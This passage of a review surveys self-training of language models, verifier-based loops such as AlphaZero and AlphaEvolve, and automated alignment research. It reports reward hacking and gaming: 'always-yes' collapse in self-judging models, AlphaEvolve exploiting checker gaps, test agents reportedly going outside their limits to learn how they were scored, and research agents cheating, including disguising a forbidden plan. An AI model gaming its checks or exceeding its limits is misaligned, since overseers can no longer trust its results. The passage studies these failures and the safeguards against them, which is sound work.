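The third training set, DAPO, had 17,398 harder problems. Accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at around three-quarters of the level eventually reached by training on the correct answers, and then collapsed. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every problem. This earns a perfect reward because 32 identical answers always match the most common one. The reward doesn't favour correct answers over unanimous ones, so training can produce this result as soon as agreeing becomes easier to learn than solving the problems. The same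 collapse happened on one of the other training sets when training ran longer.

A developer could see signs of the collapse without knowing any correct answers. The reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped, but accuracy was already falling by then.

Shafayat and colleagues tested three remedies:

- Stopping early, using problems with known answers to find the peak. One percent of DAPO, about 170 problems, was enough.
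- Taking all the votes from the starting model before training. The model can't change these labels by agreeing with itself, and it did about as well as with fresh votes but without the instability.
- Training only on the easiest third of the problems. This prevented collapse through three passes over the data, with results comparable to training with correct answers on the full set.

The third remedy worked even when the researchers picked the easy problems by how often the starting model's answers agreed with each other, which can be measured without knowing the correct answers. This fits how voting works, since the model's most common answer is right on most easy problems.

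The early gains are harder to interpret than the collapse. All the experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had also improved with random rewards, so some of the gain might have happened with any reward.

### Why the gains shrink

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe gradual levelling off with a pair of equations. The model acts as a solver when it gives a single answer and as a verifier when it picks the best of several. U_s and U_v are its average uncertainty about the answers it produces in each role, so lower values are better. The difference, G = U_s − U_v, drives the improvement. In the simplest version,

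dU_s/dt = −αkG and dU_v/dt = −βkG

where α and β determine how fast each role improves and k how strongly the gap drives both. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives dG/dt = −k(α − β)G. If the solver improves faster than the verifier, the gap shrinks exponentially, and improvement slows down with it. Over the whole of training, the solver's uncertainty falls by αG₀/(α − β), where G₀ is the gap at the start.

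Suppose U_s starts at 1.0 and U_v at 0.8, α is twice β, and the gap halves in each pass over the data. The solver's uncertainty falls to 0.8, 0.7 and 0.65 in the first three passes and approaches 0.6. Half of the improvement comes in the first pass. More passes could only bring the uncertainty closer to 0.6. A larger initial gap would lower that final value. In the full version, the gap can also level off above zero.

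Exponential curves fitted ten passes of training closely (R² above 0.9 in the main experiments). This is moderate support, because many processes that level off would fit such a curve. Sun and colleagues assumed the equations by analogy with potential energy in physics and did not derive them from how neural networks learn. Uncertainty is also an imperfect measure of ability, since a model can be confidently wrong. The equations describe how improvement levels off, so they can't predict a collapse like the one on DAPO.

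The researchers then replaced some of the selected answers with answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3. On the harder of two mathematics datasets, this raised Llama-3.2-3B's final accuracy from 49.2% to 52.5% on average. On the easier dataset, where the small model had reached 88.7% by itself and DeepSeek-V3 scored only 91.2%, accuracy fell slightly. Whether the outside answers came early or late made little difference. These accuracies are for problems used in training, so they may overstate how well the models would do on new ones.

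### Recognising facts

The trivia results suggested that models can't check facts any better than they can state them. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found that this depends on how well a model has learned the fact. They trained eight models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a disease that doesn't exist, and tested them after each pass over the data. Every model learned to recognise the facts before it could state them. In most of the models, the gap between the two abilities closed with more training. It reopened when the researchers trained the models on unrelated facts, because the models lost the ability to state the original facts faster than the ability to recognise them.

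They saw a similar pattern in commercial models. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right 50% of the time. When shown a score instead, it accepted correct scores 80% of the time and rejected wrong ones 88% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable, because random guessing would be right half the time on a yes-or-no question but almost never on a score. But if the model could judge its own answers this well, 87% of the answers it accepted would be right.

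That is probably too optimistic. The researchers supplied the wrong scores, whereas a model's own wrong answers are the ones it found most plausible. The near-zero gaps on trivia suggest that a model finds these much harder to reject, though Song and colleagues tested older models on different facts. Davidson and colleagues didn't test self-training, so it's uncertain how much of this gap a model could use to improve itself.

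When the researchers replaced the answer to an invented question and trained the models on the new version, the models stated the new answer but accepted both the old and the new. Such models can't use their own verdicts to remove outdated information. Commercial models made a related mistake with pop charts. They were worse at rejecting a song that had held a given position a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten.

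### A model that learns to say yes

A model that marks its own answers can raise its reward by becoming more lenient, which voting doesn't allow. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained Cohere's Command R7B model on requests with several requirements, such as writing exactly three bullet points and mentioning Paris. The reward depended on how many checklist items the judge accepted. The researchers chose requirements that a program can also check, so they could compare the model's verdicts with the truth.

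When the model judged itself, its score on IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. With a separate judge, a model can raise its reward only by writing answers that the judge accepts. Here the same parameters produced both answers and verdicts, so training could also raise the reward by making the verdicts more lenient. The researchers call the result "always-yes collapse".

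Using a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge avoided the damage, but the score was still 73.8% after 200 steps. The model's own verdicts seem to have contained almost nothing useful for this task.

Dash and colleagues then trained the model to judge using examples with known correct verdicts, added its own recent verdicts when repeated judgements mostly agreed, and penalised it for accepting answers that had failed part of the checklist. The best version reached 77.0% after 100 steps. This is one of the clearer recent successes for a model that judges itself during training, but a gain of 3.1 points is small on a benchmark of 541 requests, and the researchers reported the result for the best of several learning rates.

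The method also relies on examples with known verdicts and on checklists written by another model, DeepSeek-R1. In a related experiment with a separate 20-billion-parameter judge, the trained model scored 82.4% with DeepSeek-R1's checklists but only 75.1% with checklists written by the starting model. With a separate 120-billion-parameter judge, the score rose to 84.0% after 200 steps and 85.0% after 500. The self-judging runs were shorter, so the difference between 77% and 85% may overstate the advantage of a separate judge.

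### Models that write their own problems

The loop also needs problems, and in some systems the model writes these too. *LongZero* (2026) lists two such systems, Absolute Zero and R-Zero, among the methods that don't use human-written questions. These two systems get their correct answers in very different ways.

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model writes short programs and then answers questions about them. It might write a program that counts the nights between two dates and choose 30 January and 2 February as the input. Python runs the program to get the correct output, which the model then has to predict. In other tasks, the model has to find an input that gives a certain output, or work out the program from examples. A program with a bug still makes a valid problem, because the question is what the code returns, not what it should return. For the same reason,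 running the code can't establish how many nights a hotel guest should pay for.

The model also earns a reward for writing useful problems. It gets nothing if it always or never solves the problem itself. Otherwise, the reward is 1 minus its success rate, so a problem it solves once in eight tries earns 0.875 and one it solves four times earns 0.5. This formula favours the hardest problems that the model can solve at all, although Zhao and colleagues say that it favours moderate difficulty.

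Training raised the performance of coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points respectively. Two 7-billion-parameter models also improved at mathematics, by 10.9 and 15.2 points on average, despite practising only on code. The improvement may not extend to every kind of reasoning. Qi and colleagues tested the two released 7-billion-parameter models on logic puzzles, and the models solved 5.1% and 8.5%, compared with 18.1% for an ordinary instruction-trained Qwen model of similar size. The comparison was not controlled, because the Absolute Zero models started from versions without instruction training.

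R-Zero, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains two models without running a program to check answers. The challenger writes questions, and the solver answers them. According to *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026), the two train in turn, with each frozen while the other learns. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) explains that R-Zero treats the solver's most common answer to each question as correct, even if the challenger proposed a different one.

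*Learning What to Practice* (2026) gives the main part of the challenger's reward as

1 − 2 × |p − 1/2|

where p is the share of the solver's answers that match the most common one. The reward is 1 when p is 50%, 0.2 when it is 90% and 0 when the solver always agrees with itself. This steers the challenger towards questions that the solver finds hard but not hopeless. Unfortunately, these are also questions on which the solver's vote is less trustworthy. With only two possible answers, an even split gives no indication of which is right. Later systems try to get more information from the models. *Beyond Uncertainty* also rewards questions on which several versions of the solver disagree, and *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge. These extra opinions may still contain the same mistakes.

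None of these studies ran Absolute Zero and R-Zero on the same model for long enough to compare how long their improvement lasts. The closest evidence is Shafayat and colleagues' experiment on DAPO, which compared training on votes with training on correct answers, using the same model and problems. Performance peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed when the model trained on votes, but kept improving slowly when it trained on correct answers. Absolute Zero should behave more like training on correct answers, because Python's output doesn't change as the model changes, although the model could still run out of useful problems to write. R-Zero relies on votes, so it could collapse in the same way, though a steady supply of new questions might delay this.

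The reward is a poor measure of progress in such systems. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), which builds on R-Zero's code, the solver's reward dropped sharply every ten steps, when a new batch of harder questions arrived. These drops don't mean that the solver became worse. In R-Zero itself, the reward could rise merely because the solver's answers agreed with each other more often.

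### What outside labels still add

Qi and colleagues, most of them at Google, measured how closely self-training can match training with correct answers. They used puzzles in which the solver must work out which islanders always tell the truth and which always lie. They trained the models on puzzles with two or three islanders and tested them on puzzles with two to eight.

The researchers tried two kinds of self-training. In one, the model judged each answer several times and kept only the clear verdicts. In the other, it criticised and rewrote its answers, then learned from cases where it judged the first version wrong and the second right. The table shows the better of the two results for each of three Gemma 3 models.

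| Parameters | Before training | Own verdicts | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 7.8% | 8.4% | 12.5% |
| 4 billion | 31.0% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| 12 billion | 47.5% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

The largest model nearly closed the gap, and the remaining 0.8 points could be due to chance. The table reports the best of five self-training settings for each model, which makes self-training look slightly better than it is. Self-training also helped much less when models trained on more varied reasoning problems, including proofs and scientific questions whose answers nobody could check automatically. The 4-billion-parameter model improved by only 1.6 points on MATH-500 after training on these problems.

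Self-training mostly made the models more reliable at what they could already do. They were right more often on the first try, but the share of problems they solved at least once in 32 tries hardly changed. This kind of training can turn an answer the model finds occasionally into its usual answer, but it helps much less with problems the model never solves.

In another experiment, the 4-billion-parameter model trained first on puzzles with two or three people and then on puzzles with four or five. The researchers varied which stage used the correct answers.

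| First stage (2–3 people) | Second stage (4–5 people) | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Own verdicts | Own verdicts | 44.8% |
| Correct answers | Own verdicts | 48.0% |
| Own verdicts | Correct answers | 53.3% |
| Correct answers | Correct answers | 53.3% |

Giving the model correct answers for the easy puzzles had no added benefit if it later received correct answers for the harder ones. Before training, it had solved 62% of the easy puzzles and 31% of the harder ones, so its own verdicts were good enough where it was usually right. The result comes from one small model and one type of puzzle, but it suggests that developers could save their outside labels for problems the model usually gets wrong, where its own verdicts are likely to reinforce the mistake.

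## When a narrow training loop can run without human review

A model that trains only on its own judgements of its outputs usually stops improving after a few rounds, but it can keep improving for much longer when a program checks them instead. In 2017 Silver, Hubert and colleagues at DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go by playing millions of games against itself. It was given the rules and began with random moves, and nobody rated its play during training. In a loop like this, checked outputs go into training without human review, although people still write the checker and can inspect samples afterwards.

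### Six conditions

The six conditions below are based on the evidence about faulty checkers, self-training and human judges. They are not a published standard, and nobody has tested them as a set.

| Condition | A test | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The specification covers what people want | Future users look for outputs that meet the specification but that they would reject | The system gets better at the wrong task |
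| The checker passes almost no wrong answers, and no kind of wrong answer passes reliably | Experts audit a random sample of passed answers, and the developer submits many kinds of deliberately wrong ones | Training makes the wrong answers that pass more common |
| The learner cannot alter or influence the checker | Testers, including other AI systems, try to raise the score without doing the task | The score no longer measures the task |
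| Right answers turn up often enough to reinforce | The developer samples several answers per problem from the starting model and counts the problems with at least one right answer | Training stalls or mostly reinforces false positives |
| A different check on unseen cases, with repeated human audits, confirms the gains | The developer compares the rise in reward with the rise on the second check | Nobody can tell progress from exploited gaps |
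| Mistakes stay contained and reversible until then | The team restores an earlier version as a drill and lists every effect it could not undo | Errors do harm before anyone finds them |

The second condition is especially strict when right answers are rare. If a model is right 1% of the time, a checker that passes every right answer and 1% of wrong ones will pass about as many wrong answers as right ones.

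Training is also slower when right answers are rare. With eight attempts per problem, a model that is right 1% of the time produces at least one right answer for only 8% of problems. Even with very large groups of attempts and a perfect checker, the equation Rad and colleagues derived implies that this model needs 3.7 times as long to reach 50% accuracy as one that starts at 10%. They also predict that training will concentrate on whichever kind of right answer was most common at the start. That hardly matters for arithmetic, but in a search for new ideas the rare answers may be the valuable ones.

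A learner is hardest to keep away from the checker when it can operate a computer. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested went outside the limits set for them, reportedly to learn how the test scored them. An agent that can read the grading script may find out which wrong answers pass, so blocking changes to the script is not enough.

### What an audit can rule out

Suppose a loop has produced 100,000 outputs, and experts find no faults in a random sample of 300. If a share p of all the outputs were faulty, the chance of a clean sample would be

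(1 − p)³⁰⁰

For p = 1%, this is 4.9%, so the experts can say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 1%, which still allows about 1,000 faulty outputs.

If reviewers find no faults in a sample of n outputs, the upper limit on the fault rate is about 3/n. Lowering the limit to 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 reviews with no faults, which would cost $258,000 at GDPval's average of $86 per expert review. Reviewing 300 outputs would cost $25,800 and give a limit of 1%, or about 1.6% if reviewers found one fault.

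The calculation assumes that the experts recognise every fault they see. If they recognise only half, finding no faults in a sample of 300 is compatible with a fault rate of about 2%. A sample can also miss a rare but dangerous fault by chance. If a fault affects one output in a thousand, a sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of containing it.

The limit no longer applies once the model is trained further, because it describes only the version that produced the sample. Rad and colleagues note that a checker's error rates may drift during training. A developer who audits 300 outputs at each of ten stages therefore can't combine them into a sample of 3,000 and claim a limit of 0.1% for the final model. An audit of finished code stays valid longer, because the code stays the same until someone edits it.

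### Speeding up a numerical routine

Suppose a company wants to speed up a routine that calculates the variance of sensor readings, which measures how spread out they are. The existing routine finds the mean and then averages the squared distances from it. A language model proposes edits to the code, and a program keeps the versions that give correct answers in less time.

Computers round numbers, so adding the same readings in a different order may change the last digit. The specification therefore can't require identical answers, and the company has to decide how large a difference it will accept and for which readings. The company also has to limit memory use, or the loop might produce a fast version that doesn't fit on its devices. Engineers who use the routine could test the specification by looking for versions that satisfy it but they would refuse to install.

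Checking the answers is harder than it seems, even though the old routine can supply the right answer for any list. A well-known shortcut takes the mean of the squares and subtracts the square of the mean. It is mathematically equal to the old routine's formula and reads the list only once. For readings of 1, 2 and 3, both give 0.67. For readings of 100,000,001, 100,000,002 and 100,000,003, the right answer is still 0.67, but the shortcut gives 0 in standard double-precision arithmetic because the computer can't store such large squares exactly.

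If the checker used only random readings between 0 and 100, the shortcut would pass every time, and the loop would favour it because it is fast. The company should therefore test the checker on this version and others known to be bad before it starts the loop.

The company can keep the candidates from influencing the checker by running each one in a restricted environment and timing it from outside. It should also generate new readings for every run, because a candidate could otherwise store earlier answers and look them up instead of calculating. Testers can then try to get a good score with code that calculates nothing.

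Right answers are plentiful because the loop starts from a working routine. If 2% of edits make the routine faster without breaking it, 100 edits have an 87% chance of including at least one improvement. A short trial would show whether the real share is close to 2%.

A second check is necessary even if every answer is right, because timings are noisy. Suppose repeated timings of the same code have a standard deviation of 2%, and the loop tries 1,000 versions that are all exactly as fast as the original. The best one will appear about 6.5% faster. The company should time that version again on other machines, with real readings that the loop never used. An expert should also read the code and, if possible, prove that its errors stay within the agreed limit for all permitted readings.

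Until then, the company can keep using the old routine and run the new one alongside it. After the release, it can switch back to the old routine within minutes, but it can't undo a decision that someone made because of a wrong result. If the variance triggers an alarm on a machine, the release should wait for the proof, because a false 0 could hide a vibration that destroys the machine.

This loop can meet all six conditions mainly because a slow routine already gives the right answers.

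### Games and formal proofs

AlphaZero met the conditions about as well as any system has. The rules of each game decided who won, and the system couldn't change them. In each position, its neural network guided a search through possible continuations. Training adjusted the network to predict the moves the search favoured and the result of the game. AlphaZero generated all its games by playing itself, so its opponent was always about as strong as it was, and even an early version could win often enough to learn. Unlike models trained on majority votes, it couldn't raise its reward by agreeing with itself.

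Matches against other programs provided a separate check. In 2017 AlphaZero won 28 of 100 chess games against Stockfish, then one of the strongest programs, and drew the other 72. Critics objected to Stockfish's settings, but in a 1,000-game match published the next year, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. Its mistakes in training wasted computing time but did no other harm.

AlphaProof, a later DeepMind system, applied a similar method to mathematics, with Lean checking each proof. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes training it on millions of problems that software had translated into Lean. Nature Asia (2025) puts the number at 80 million. A mistranslated problem does little harm in training, because a valid proof of the wrong statement is still a valid proof. A mistranslation would matter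 a great deal in a competition, so people translated the competition problems by hand.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generated millions of variants and learned from them before returning to the original problems. Some variants were presumably easier, so the system could learn from proofs of those before it could solve the originals.

Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. This matched the level of a silver medallist, although Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025) notes that the result took several days of computation. The problems were new, so the gains from training were real. It is less certain how far those gains extend, and Nature Asia mentions that the researchers found limitations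 on other kinds of difficult problem.

### AlphaEvolve and its successors

AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses language models to improve computer programs. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) explains that these models stay fixed during the search, so no model is trained on the problem. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. A person supplies a starting program and a function that scores any version of it. Language models propose edits, the function scores each new version, and the system stores the results in a database. The system then includes a selection of good and varied versions in the prompts for the next edits.

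Novikov and colleagues used the system on several parts of Google's own infrastructure.

| Task | Result | Check during the search | Later check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning jobs to machines in data centres | Recovered 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average | Simulation with past workloads | Unseen recent workloads, then measurements after release |
| Dividing up matrix multiplications used to train Gemini | 23% faster on average, which cut total training time by 1% | Running times for half of a set of real input shapes | Running times for the other half |
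| FlashAttention, a core calculation in language models | 32% faster | Comparison with the original code on random inputs | Experts confirmed that the code is right for all possible inputs |

In the first two tasks, the researchers also limited what the search could change. The scheduling rule only ranks machines that another program has already found able to run the job, and the matrix rule only decides how to split up a calculation. A bad version could waste resources but couldn't give a wrong answer. Few tasks allow such a restriction, but in those that do, it removes most of the danger of false positives. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that the scheduling rule had been in use for more than a year by the time of the announcement.

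The system also worked on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best general method needed 49 and had stood for 56 years. The checker rounded the numbers in each solution to the nearest whole or half number before testing it, to rule out solutions that were only approximately right.

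Other mathematical checkers had gaps that a search could exploit. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) used AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and reported this as a "cheating phenomenon". Some problems require a function to be positive everywhere, but a program can test it at only a limited number of points, so a function that dips below zero between those points would pass. Fixed model weights don't prevent this, because the search itself keeps whatever scores well.

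Setting up a problem for AlphaEvolve took at most a few hours on average, but Georgiev and colleagues found that the system always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem. In one case, they asked it for small sets of points with a certain geometric property, and it found much smaller sets as soon as they told it that these were possible. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that led the system to valid solutions. The search runs without review, but people may have to run it many times before they know what to ask for.

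Some results also needed human checking at the end. For one family of geometric problems, AlphaEvolve found a construction in three dimensions, a second AI system wrote a proof, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean. In four dimensions, the proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked it by hand.

Later systems divide the work the same way. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source version and reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, so the method doesn't depend on Google's models. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies the method to calculations on encrypted data. People write the instructions, the starting code and the evaluator, and only correct programs go back into the database. Google Cloud, which sells access to AlphaEvolve, likewise tells customers to define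 the "ground truth" evaluator themselves.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists a wide range of newer results. The system helped reduce errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%, and raised the share of electricity-grid problems for which a neural network found a workable solution from 14% to more than 88%. In two days it improved the rules for managing a computer's cache, a task that had previously taken months of human effort. A program can measure the results of all three tasks. The developer reported these successes itself, and the list doesn't include how often the method failed.

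### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

The same approach can automate some research on AI safety. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents reduce ten known faults in small language models, including deception and giving in to users' mistaken beliefs. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, applied it to the small model for about 30 minutes and submitted the result to a separate evaluator, which scored it on three to five benchmarks.

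The score was the geometric mean, across benchmarks, of the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed. A method that closed 40% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 27%. An agent therefore couldn't do well by improving results on only the easiest benchmark. The evaluator also disqualified any method that clearly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

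For all ten faults, the top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents did not know about. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In almost every comparison, they improved results on Petri, an automated audit designed to provoke misbehaviour over several turns of conversation. In a separate trial, agents optimised only one benchmark and the improvement did not generalise, evidently because that benchmark left out too much of what the researchers wanted.

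The agents met their measured targets, but people had chosen them. Chen and colleagues picked the ten faults, validated the benchmarks and decided which abilities to protect. They acknowledge that the methods may have harmed abilities they didn't measure, and that agents have nothing to optimise when a fault is too new or rare to have a benchmark.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that alignment research without such clear measures could produce results that look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers could then be wrongly confident that a system is safe. Chen and colleagues limit their claims to faults that researchers can already measure.

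The researchers took precautions against cheating. The agents submitted trained models and never saw the test questions, and the operating system blocked access to the hidden data. A model also reviewed each method's code before it ran. Even so, a later review found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a lucky score. In others, agents formatted their training data like a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the 39 attempts became a reported result.

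The true number could be higher, because Claude Opus 4.8 both ran the agents and confirmed the cases, and it may have missed tricks the agents had thought of. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. The precautions were good enough for this experiment, but the experiment didn't test them against an agent determined to get around them.

In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best result, which used only about 2,400 examples, scored 65% on Petri. The released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. But Sonnet 5 optimised the Petri score directly, so Petri could not serve as an independent check. The main experiments are better evidence, even though they used much smaller models.

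Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven faults that the researchers covered, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. The comparison favoured the agents, because they could revise their methods and the researchers couldn't, and because the agents' best score came from about 150 attempts. But an agent costs about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so a long automated search can still be worthwhile.

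### How far such loops should spread

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, want AI systems to learn mainly from experience. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they criticise training on human prejudgement, in which a person rates an action before seeing its consequences. A system trained this way can't learn strategies that its raters underestimate. Silver and Sutton would base rewards on measured consequences and let users influence which measurements count.

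AlphaZero is strong evidence for their view, since it surpassed human players without learning from human games or ratings. AlphaEvolve is a more practical example. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, says it proposed a chip circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next generation of AI chips. An engineer who judged the design by its appearance might have rejected it.

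These successes show the drawback of having people judge answers in advance, but they don't show that a system can do without people to choose its goals. Sutton's "Bitter Lesson" is the claim that general methods using more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Zhou and colleagues argue that in games, code and mathematics, those general methods worked alongside evaluators that defined success. A measured consequence can also be the wrong goal, as early bookings may be for a hotel, or it can come too late to be useful in training.

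Weston and Foerster (2025) argue for co-improvement, in which people and AI systems do research together and both get better at it. In Li and colleagues' summary, research agents still get their best results when they work with people, and this is probably also the safer path. Weston is one of Li's co-authors, so Li's paper isn't independent support for the idea.

The evidence on whether human input improves performance is mixed. Human direction improved the tests that agents wrote in Li and colleagues' AutoBenchmark experiment, and expert advice improved AlphaEvolve's results. But when Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's idea, those runs did no better than 30 others in which the agents chose their own direction. The agents in both groups had read the same published research, so the comparison suggests only that they didn't need a person to choose among human ideas, not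 that those ideas are useless.

The difference may come from what was left to decide. Chen and colleagues' agents already had benchmarks, so a person could help only with the method, whereas the AutoBenchmark agents still had to work out what was worth measuring. AlphaEvolve fits this explanation less well, because its users also gave useful advice about methods. However, it relied on older models, and stronger ones may need less such advice.

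None of these experiments tested whether joint research is safer. Adding a person doesn't guarantee that it is, because people can adopt a model's suggestions too readily or approve work without examining it. Weston and Foerster's argument is most convincing for tasks without a trustworthy checker, where somebody has to notice that the target is wrong. For the variance routine, having a person approve every edit would slow the search and might let through more errors than a good set of tests would.
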